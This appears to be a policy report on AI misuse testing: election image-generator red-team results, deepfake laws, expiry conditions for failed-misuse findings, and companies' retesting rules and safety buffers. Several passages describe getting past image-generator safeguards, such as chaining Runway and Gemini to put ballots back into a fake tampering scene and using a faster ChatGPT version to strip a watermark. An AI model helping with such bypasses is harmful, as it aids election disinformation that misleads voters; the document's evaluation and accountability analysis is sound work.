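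In August 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave three image generators the same 20 prompts based on false stories. *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 complied with two, Midjourney with nine and Grok with 16. When DALL-E 3 refused to show Trump before a cheering crowd, it offered a picture of a generic politician instead.

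| Date | Testers | Tool | Fakes produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | CCDH | Four tools together | 41% |
| Early 2024 | CCDH | Midjourney | 65% |
| Mid-2024 | CCDH | Midjourney | 40% |
| Mid-2024 | CCDH | ChatGPT | About 3% |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 20 |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | Midjourney | 9 of 20 |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | Grok | 16 of 20 |
| Late 2025 | NewsGuard | Google's Nano Banana Pro | 30 of 30 |
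| October 2026 | NewsGuard | OpenAI's new image generator | 80% |

OpenAI's low figure did not last. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new generator made false images of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The 2024 result, two successes in 20 tries, is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to 32%, so chance alone cannot explain the rise. The two tests used different false stories, which may account for some of the difference, but the 2024 refusals no longer accurately describe OpenAI's tools.

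Google's tools changed even more sharply. Journalists at Columbia University had tested six generators and found Gemini among the most restrictive. Then, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, an October release began to allow realistic images of politicians such as Biden and Trump. NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, on 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, and the model illustrated all of them on the first attempt. Google appears to have changed its policy, so attackers did not need to find a way around the old refusals.

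The Brennan Center's tests are more useful for measuring change because the testers ran the same image prompts twice. In the first round, between February and August 2026, every tool produced some convincing false content. Ahmed reports that in October, Meta AI made a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. ChatGPT had become stricter and answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one of the companies behind the six generators had made real safety improvements.

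ChatGPT's improvement seems to contradict NewsGuard's result from the same month. The most likely explanation is that the Brennan Center asked for scenes of election fraud and NewsGuard asked for embarrassing pictures of candidates, so a company could tighten its rules for one kind of image but not the other. NewsGuard may also have tested a newer version. Either way, a general claim that ChatGPT makes or refuses to make election fakes would have been too broad.

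Refusals also varied within a single product. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT would not remove a watermark reading "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" from a fake government memo, while the faster version removed it on request. Some refusals were partial. Runway, a video and image generator, drew a person tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. A test of Runway alone would have recorded a failed attempt, but an attacker can use both tools. In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) concluded from the first round that users could easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular models.

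With text, by contrast, all six chatbots that the Brennan Center tested declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure, although they made some factual errors. This helps people who ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true, but it offers less protection against propagandists, who can give the chatbot a more innocent-looking task, as the Iranian operatives presumably did.

In both the August 2024 and October 2026 tests, at least one widely available tool complied with most requests for political fakes. Refusals therefore cannot be the main reason fakes had so little visible effect on the elections of those years. The remaining possible explanations are audiences, distribution and the risks to people who use fakes.

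### What lawmakers acted on

The clearest response to an actual event came after the Biden robocall. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the call, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on robocalls, so robocalls that use them are illegal without the recipient's consent. It later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. The agency could act quickly because it already had a law, tiplines for reports and enforcement experience. It also did not need to prove that the call had affected votes. Nobody has shown what effect the call had, and it may have changed few votes.

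State legislatures responded to both events and forecasts. Texas and California passed laws against some election deepfakes in 2019, when the concern was almost entirely about future harm. By December 2024, PolitiFact counted sixteen states with laws on AI in elections, some passed after the robocall. The rules differ from state to state, and Franz and Ridout blame these differences for the many AI ads that did not disclose how they were made. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that federal law still did not regulate AI in political ads shortly before the midterms.

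The European Commission was acting on a forecast when it proposed labels for deepfakes in April 2021, before most of today's image generators existed. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires developers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. The small effect of deepfakes in 2024 is not a strong argument against such rules, because labels also help people who want to know whether a picture is real, even if it would not have changed their vote.

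California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires companies to label AI images with their origin and to offer free tools for detecting them. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots did not look for the labels, so a voter who asked one whether a picture was genuine could still get the wrong answer.

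OpenAI made the clearest decision to rely on the absence of harm when it published the full GPT-2. Lawmakers who want to repeal or weaken deepfake laws could make a similar argument, since the predicted wave did not arrive in 2024 or 2026. They would first need to check whether the laws helped prevent it. If *Generative Propaganda* is right that legal risk discourages consultants from making deceptive fakes, removing that risk would change one of the conditions under which deepfakes had little effect.

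## Reporting a failed attempt with expiry conditions

When OpenAI published GPT-2, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse "so far". Readers could tell that the finding might change, but not when they should stop relying on it. Someone reporting a failed attempt can address this by describing the attempt in enough detail for others to compare it with later conditions, and by adding an expiry condition, which is a date or event after which nobody should rely on the result without checking it again.

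### What a later reader needs

Hong and colleagues put the most important detail of the 2025 laboratory trial in their paper's title, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Anyone who cites the paper by title repeats how old the models were and who used them. The paper came out in February 2026, so someone who knew only that date might assume the models were about half a year newer than they were.

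The paper also covers most of the other things a later reader needs.

| What to state | How the 2025 laboratory trial reported it |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions and test dates | Model series from three companies; 26 June to 22 August 2025; dates on which new models arrived |
| Safeguards on or off | Safety classifiers off |
| Elicitation and budget | Four-hour introduction to chatbots; free use during sessions; at most 1.4 million tokens per person in total |
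| Who tried, and how often | 153 people with little laboratory experience; 39 sessions; unlimited attempts at each task |
| What counted as success | All three core tasks, each with a measured standard |
| Upper bound | Success rate on a typical task probably no more than 2.6 times as high with AI |
| Distance from success | Share of each group that reached each of 22 steps |
| Claim not being made | Not an estimate of the worst that leading models could do |
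| Expiry condition | None, though the paper warns that models and users will change |

People in the trial used the models lightly. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than the 2.5 million that AISI allows a model for a single narrow cyber task. The trial is therefore weak evidence about an AI agent that works on a laboratory problem for hours by itself.

A clear definition of success lets later testers apply the same standard. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to produce a set amount of harmless virus. The researchers cut that amount to a fifth after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI. Because they disclosed the change, a team that repeats the trial can compare success rates by the same standard.

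The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. Stein-Perlman (2025) writes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. If every attempt fails, the report should give the upper bound on the success rate, because the true rate may still be above zero.

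Testers also need to explain how they counted refusals, as *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends for any reported rate. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and tries but fails at the other 40. Only those 40 are failures of ability, so the upper bound is about 7%, rather than the 3% a reader might infer from "0 out of 100" alone. The same study advises companies to give the test date in any safety claim.

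*Frontier Lag* proposes a reporting standard whose three core items are the model version, the level of capability that the claim concerns, and whether the model used a reasoning mode. Reporting all three would add about two sentences to a typical methods section.

### Dates, events and indicators

These details help an expert judge whether a result still applies. Other readers need a simpler signal, which can be a date, an event or an indicator.

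A date is the easiest expiry condition to use. Anyone can check it without following AI news, and it allows for changes that outsiders can't see, such as a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret. But the timing of new capabilities is hard to predict, so a date can come too late. If someone had claimed in February 2026 that no model could complete AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, and had set the claim to expire after six months, it would have become false about four months before it expired. A date can also pass while the result is still true, and if that happens often, readers may start to ignore dates.

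An expiry condition can name an event likely to make the result out of date, such as the release of a new model, a test with a larger computing budget, or the arrival of an open-weight model with the same ability. The wording has to be specific. "Until a new model comes out" would have been useless for the laboratory trial, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while it was running. "Until a developer treats one of its models as able to help with known biological weapons" would have been better, and Anthropic had met that condition by September 2026. Events can also be easy to miss. For example, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed AISI's Cooling Tower range had the same name as the version that failed.

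*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation regulators decide whether a software tool used in certifying aircraft systems keeps its approval. The approval stands if neither the tool nor its surroundings have changed. If only the surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant must work out which parts of the approval are affected and renew them. The approval lapses unless the applicant meets these requirements. If the same rule applied to failed misuse attempts, a developer could not cite an old result for an updated model until it had shown that the update made no relevant difference.

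An indicator is a quick test that stands in for a slower one, and the old result expires when a model exceeds a set score on the quick test. Researchers could collect the questions that participants in the laboratory trial asked about assembling DNA, put them to each new model, and count how often it recommends the right materials. This might take days, whereas the trial took eight weeks. The test would be relevant because many participants failed after choosing the wrong materials.

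Indicators work only if a model has to pass the simpler test before it can do the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a model might find another route to the dangerous task, or might gain the dangerous ability at the same time as the one meant to give warning. Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Stein-Perlman reports that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it no longer thought one set of biology tests could rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, the company did not mention this and said only that its models were below the threshold.

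Each kind of condition misses different changes, so it is safest to state all three and let the result expire when the first one is met. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly requires a review of evidence when its validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to combine periodic assessments, reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

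Suppose a stated event would catch 70% of the changes that make a result false, and an indicator would catch 60%. If they miss changes independently, together they would catch 88% (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). The true figure is probably lower, because they will often miss the same changes, such as a private improvement in tools. The expiry date limits how long people keep relying on the result after both have missed a change.

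Under this rule, some results will expire while they are still true. An expired result usually calls only for a retest, since it is not evidence that the model has become dangerous. If the date arrives but the event has not happened and the indicator is still low, the developer can publish a new date and cite those findings as the reason. Zietsman adds that a document should name who must start the review. Otherwise, everyone may assume that someone else is monitoring the conditions.

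### Two rewrites

A reporter might have summed up the laboratory trial as "AI cannot help novices build viruses." This is much too broad. "AI" includes models that did not exist in 2025, and "cannot" turns an inconclusive comparison into a limit on ability. "Build viruses" suggests a complete project, although participants did separate tasks with materials that the researchers supplied. A better version is longer but still fits in a news story:

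> In a trial of 153 beginners, those with the leading chatbots of mid-2025 did about as well as those with only the internet at three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The trial was too small to rule out that chatbots doubled the success rate. It did not test newer models, so a more recent trial would be a better guide after August 2026.

The first sentence will stay true because it describes a past event. After August 2026, a year after the trial ended, readers should no longer treat the finding as evidence about current models. If the reporter had also named the DNA questions as an indicator, newer models might well have passed it by November 2026, since they no longer made several of the old models' mistakes. In this case, the date alone would probably have been enough.

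Companies' system cards often contain equally bare statements. For example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern for ASL-3 bioweapons-related capabilities". Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic did not explain how it decided this, what most of its thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on.

Suppose a developer writes, "Model X does not reach our threshold for autonomous cyber attacks." With invented figures, a fuller version might read:

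> On 1 March 2027, we tested the release version of Model X (0301) on a 32-step simulated attack, with refusals and filters off. After three engineers spent four weeks improving its tools, the model completed none of 100 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, so its success rate with this setup is probably below 3% (95% confidence). Its best run reached step 14. Our threshold is a 10% success rate, which we could not have ruled out if five or more runs had succeeded. We did not test Model X against active defenders or with skilled attackers using it. This result expires after 1 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model, if an open-weight model with similar scores completes the attack, or if Model X averages 16 steps in our monthly check with the best tools then available.

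The developer lets readers check its reasoning by giving the number of successes that would have changed its conclusion. A model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed in four or fewer of 100 runs only about 2% of the time, but in five or fewer about 6% of the time. Five successes would therefore be too many to rule out the 10% threshold at 95% confidence.

The three-month limit roughly matches the expiry calculation for a good test, assuming that an absent ability takes 12 months to arrive on average and that the developer accepts a 25% chance of being wrong. The condition about open-weight models matters because anyone can build tools for them. If better tools let a similar model finish the attack, they would probably help Model X too.

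### What existing standards ask for

The closest existing standard is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological test questions and tasks. A developer must identify the model version, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. It must also give the margin of error, explain which scores would show that a dangerous capability is absent, and describe what evidence would have falsified its conclusions. STREAM does not fully cover red-team exercises or uplift trials, and it grades only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

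In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three reports predated the standard and were among the most detailed that companies had published. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have falsified the conclusions.

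Missing details can hide differences between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, so the newer model seemed no better. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google's report included no human scores. Reed and colleagues added them from other sources and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others.

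Even a report with all these details may not explain why the results imply that a model is safe. Stein-Perlman's main criticism is that companies usually omit this explanation. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests in its report, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model had not yet reached that point. Without that explanation, readers can't identify the changes that would undermine the conclusion, so it is hard to tell when it will expire.

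Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that testers have considered all the relevant threats, that their test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out the model's abilities well enough. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to act.

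A declared assumption can also serve as an expiry condition. If a developer assumes that attackers have no better tools than its own testers, its result expires when someone publishes a better tool. Barnett and Thiergart also suggest that regulators could halt development if developers cannot adequately justify their assumptions. They think many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so this rule could stop a great deal of development. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the rule.

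None of the main reporting standards asks for an expiry date. STREAM comes closest, because it asks developers to predict how better tools and elicitation might improve a model's performance over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish its parameters. For full credit, they must also estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. In STREAM's invented example, a developer expects users to improve the model's performance 1.3-fold within three to four months, which would probably trigger a higher level of concern. An expiry date of three months would be a natural conclusion, but the developer can get full credit without giving one, which leaves readers to decide when to stop relying on the result.

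Government guidance is less specific. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks for an evaluation's purpose, methods, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests but not how to interpret their results. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

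Some proposals go further. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks which predefined triggers, such as a change in the model or a test that has become too easy, require people to reconsider an evaluation. These triggers mainly concern whether the test is still useful, but they could also apply to old results. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to have explicit validity conditions and to lapse automatically when key assumptions fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why, and that the case describe what model behaviour would invalidate it. A developer that wanted to publish expiry conditions could therefore take most of what it needs from these proposals.

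### Practical objections

Any exact expiry date will look somewhat arbitrary, since results become unreliable gradually. But readers may treat a result with no date as permanent, which is much harder to defend. A developer can make the date less arbitrary by briefly giving the reason for it, such as "three months, because we expect better tools by then". Outsiders can then challenge the reason, and the developer can change the date if the reason proves wrong.

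Detailed conditions could also help attackers. If a developer reveals that its model fails only because it lacks a particular tool, an attacker learns which tool to build. Test dates, version names and sample sizes carry much less risk. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers. McCaslin and colleagues let a company omit sensitive details from its report if it gives them to an independent third party, which vouches for them in the report.

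The developer could publish an expiry condition's date and general type of event, and give the exact indicator and score to a government institute. The institute would announce when a model passed that score. Because the announcement would also alert attackers, the institute might first need to give the developer a short time to strengthen its safeguards.

Too many caveats can make readers stop paying attention, and they may remember only the headline. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines a section labeled "Persuasion Score: Medium" in OpenAI's report on GPT-4o. Below the label, OpenAI explained that the model only "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk, and only for text, not for voice. Samadi thinks the label can spread more easily than these qualifications.

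The most important limit therefore belongs in the headline or main sentence, as in the title of Hong and colleagues' paper. A news headline could read "Mid-2025 chatbots gave beginners no clear edge in virus lab work". The next sentence can give the limit most likely to change a reader's decision, and the rest can go in a standard box at the end. AISI similarly advises evaluators to make their headline findings understandable to non-specialists without leaving out the technical detail. Writers can omit general warnings that AI is changing quickly, because these apply to every result and don't help readers decide when to check this one.

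Expiry conditions are also little use if nobody returns to an old article, and newsrooms have no mistake to correct in an article that was accurate when it appeared. Reporters can plan for this by writing sentences that won't need correction, using the past tense, giving the date of the test, and saying when to look for something newer. The test date should be in the sentence itself, since people often quote a sentence without the article's publication date.

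Testers can keep a web page for each result, marked as current, expired or replaced by a newer test, and ask reporters to link to it. They would then need to update one page instead of asking every newsroom to change its article. The page could automatically mark a result as expired on the stated date, but somebody would still have to watch for events and run the indicator. If the testers lose their funding or move on to other work, the date may be the only condition that still takes effect.

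## Retesting rules and decisions that rest on past failures

An expiry condition has no effect unless somebody repeats the test or stops relying on the result. For most failed misuse attempts, nobody is responsible for doing either. AI companies are the main exception, because they have published rules on when they will reassess their models, and some of those rules are now legally binding.

The companies need such rules because they have often relied on failures when deciding to release models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that, until then, the company had been confident its models were safe to deploy because of the models' own limitations. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026),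 a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels still counts as an acceptable risk. In each case, a negative result lets the company release a model, and the retesting rule determines how long the company can rely on that result.

### When companies test again

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to account for fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it finished one round of tests three days late. It thought the extra time had produced better elicitation, so in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

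Better elicitation makes a negative result more reliable, but waiting longer between tests can add more uncertainty than the better elicitation removes. Suppose a careful test leaves a 2.4% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a rushed test leaves an 11% chance, and an ability the model lacks takes 12 months on average to appear. The chance that the ability is present is then 41% six months after the careful test, compared with 31% three months after the rushed test.

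Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February. Under the version in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

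GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall level of risk. They also reassess old models, even unchanged ones, which gives Anthropic a regular occasion to consider new tools and jailbreaks. But the company does not commit to rerunning any particular test for a report, so it could cite an old negative result without repeating the test.

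Readers could easily have missed the end of the old schedule. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Anthropic's announcement of the February rewrite did not mention that the fourfold trigger had been removed. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted in the rewrite, the announcement omitted 27 and only partly identified another 31. Across seven companies, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. These shares are approximate because AI models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

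OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no regular interval for retesting. The company tests a new or changed deployment, such as publishing a model's parameters or letting users fine-tune it, if the model might plausibly cross one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might get out of a model, and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". This addresses the right problem but lets the company choose when to reassess. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

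Testing during development can end reliance on a negative finding much sooner than a fixed schedule would. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in Astra, a forthcoming model. The company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

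Google DeepMind makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether to repeat it, the company looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run quick versions of its danger tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, describes it as improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

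### Waiting to notice a jump

The December 2025 assessment of 12 companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, criticises rules under which a developer retests only after noticing a jump in capability. The full test exists to find dangerous abilities that a quick check would miss, so the quick check is a poor way to decide whether to run it. If the quick check detected 80% of the jumps that matter, the developer would have a 67% chance of missing at least one of five such jumps (1 − 0.8^5). Setting a fixed date for retesting would limit how long a missed jump stayed hidden.

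A quick check of the model also can't reveal a new jailbreak or a better attack tool that someone else has built. The same assessment gave ten of the 12 companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring outside changes, such as the falling cost of elicitation. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such a target, it is hard to tell when a finding that a model "will not" help no longer holds.

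METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the 12 companies' policies address how often to test. Yet the December assessment gave seven of the companies 10% or less for testing frequency, so several evidently mention timing without committing to a schedule. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic scored 100% for combining a time limit with a compute trigger, a combination it dropped two months later.

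### Computing power as a trigger

A compute trigger appeals to developers and regulators because they can check it without running a danger test. But models can improve without using more computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

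This is a serious problem for rules that count only operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so on Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below that threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which would likely include more of them.

Anthropic's old trigger was better designed, because effective compute includes algorithmic gains. If better algorithms raised efficiency sixfold a year and computing power stayed the same, effective compute would rise fourfold in about nine months, but a trigger that counted only operations would never go off. However, a company has to estimate its algorithmic gains, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Neither kind of trigger covers a model that becomes more useful because somebody builds better software around it. A rise in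 compute can be a good reason to test sooner, but a company has little justification for putting off a test just because compute hasn't risen much.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, explains how the company applies the Code. It says that OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. Examples include further training, riskier uses and a serious incident.

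OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception could let an old result stand for too long if a company looks only at the model, because an agent can improve while its model stays the same. AISI raised one agent's success rate by nearly ten percentage points in two weeks without changing the underlying model.

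When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it also records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for doing so may no longer hold. These are very close to expiry conditions, but how useful they are to outsiders depends on whether OpenAI publishes them with the result.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, although according to the December assessment it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promised to retest every six months could break that promise by being three days late, but it would be much harder to show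 that a company had broken a promise to retest "as appropriate".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. These reports can help correct a claim that a kind of misuse has not happened, but only after an incident has occurred.

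Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check whether a company had carried out the retests it promised, though this would be hard if the promise were vague.

| Rule | What prompts a reassessment or report | Regular interval | Who decides | What follows |
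|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Published analysis; decisions on release and development |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold | None | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Stronger safeguards before release if the model reaches a threshold |
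| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | First release; later, a material gain in capability | None | The company's internal governance bodies | A response plan if the model reaches an alert level |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Loss of the basis for accepting the risk | A decision every six months, with three exceptions | The company | An updated model report |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Yearly review of the framework | The company | A public report; possible fines |
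| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | No retesting interval | The company, under its own framework | A report within 72 hours; possible fines |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No set event | Yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors | An outside check on the developer |

### How large a safety buffer has to be

Even a company that tests on schedule needs a safety buffer, because a model can improve between tests and safeguards take time to strengthen. If ability grows steadily, the required ratio between the dangerous level and the alarm level is

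buffer = 2^((test interval + response time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of eight hours, and the company tests every six months and needs another two months to strengthen its safeguards. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the horizon could grow 3.3-fold over those eight months. The alarm level therefore needs a 3.3-fold buffer, which puts it at about 2.5 hours. The table gives the buffer for other cases with the same two-month response time, with the alarm level in brackets.

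| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5-fold (5.2 hours) | 2-fold (4 hours) | 3.4-fold (2.4 hours) |
| 4.7 months | 2.1-fold (3.8 hours) | 3.3-fold (2.5 hours) | 7.9-fold (1 hour) |
| 3.6 months | 2.6-fold (3.1 hours) | 4.7-fold (1.7 hours) | 15-fold (32 minutes) |

If outsiders might build tools that double the horizon the testers measured, the buffer has to double too. In the first example, the alarm would then have to be set at about 1.2 hours. A company that tests rarely while progress is fast has to set the alarm so low that many harmless models would trigger it.

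Progress sometimes comes in jumps, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range. A single new model could cross an entire buffer based on average growth without warning, so the company also has to test new models before release, and preferably during training.

Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger an alarm and the dangerous level. In theory, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm would be at most two-thirds of the way to the dangerous level by the next test. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

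Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer is too small. It may also change a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sensible when the original threshold was too low, but it lets the company move a threshold just after a model reaches it, which is when an outside reviewer would be most useful.

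### Trials that take longer than a release

Human trials fit poorly into any of these schedules, since four new frontier models came out during the 2025 laboratory trial. In February 2026, METR proposed running quick benchmarks on every new model and a large human trial about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do. One trial could include several models.

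The results would still be fairly old. The findings of the 2025 trial came out nearly eight months after it began. If every trial took that long and a new one finished every six months, the latest result would always describe models that were between about eight and 14 months old. Results that old are acceptable for checking a benchmark, because the old benchmark scores are still available for comparison, but they would be a poor basis for clearing a new model directly.

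Money is a smaller obstacle than time. The trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost about $3.8 million. METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to rerun, but it loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which often happens within months. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money, and suggests that AI companies could pool their funding or government institutes could run the trials.

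METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters against chemical and biological misuse probably took months to develop. In the buffer calculation, increasing the response time from two months to six would raise the buffer from 3.3-fold to 5.9-fold. A company with a tested filter ready to switch on can therefore tolerate a much later warning.

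The proposal assumes that the company can tighten its safeguards after release. If misuse is unlikely, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. METR does not extend the argument to irreversible releases, to cases where the stakes are too high, or to long gaps between trials. Even the release of a closed model is only partly reversible, because a company can't take back the answers it has given or recover stolen parameters.

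### Releases that nobody can undo

A company can't undo the release of a model's parameters if a later test shows that the decision was wrong. If it released them because attempts to misuse the model failed, that result has to hold against all later tools. Suppose a tool that makes the model dangerous would arrive after three years on average, with the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't already. The chance that it has arrived is 28% after one year and 81% after five.

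In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open-weight models at that time nor ruled out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to respond.

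NTIA treated the lack of evidence as provisional, and its plan amounted to a retesting rule for policy. The government can introduce restrictions later, but they would not remove the models that developers had released in the meantime. Monitoring therefore also needs a buffer large enough to cover the time it takes to gather evidence and pass a rule. Two years after the report, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, about three months after the first closed model did. A government that waited for the closed model's success before drafting a rule would probably have been too late.

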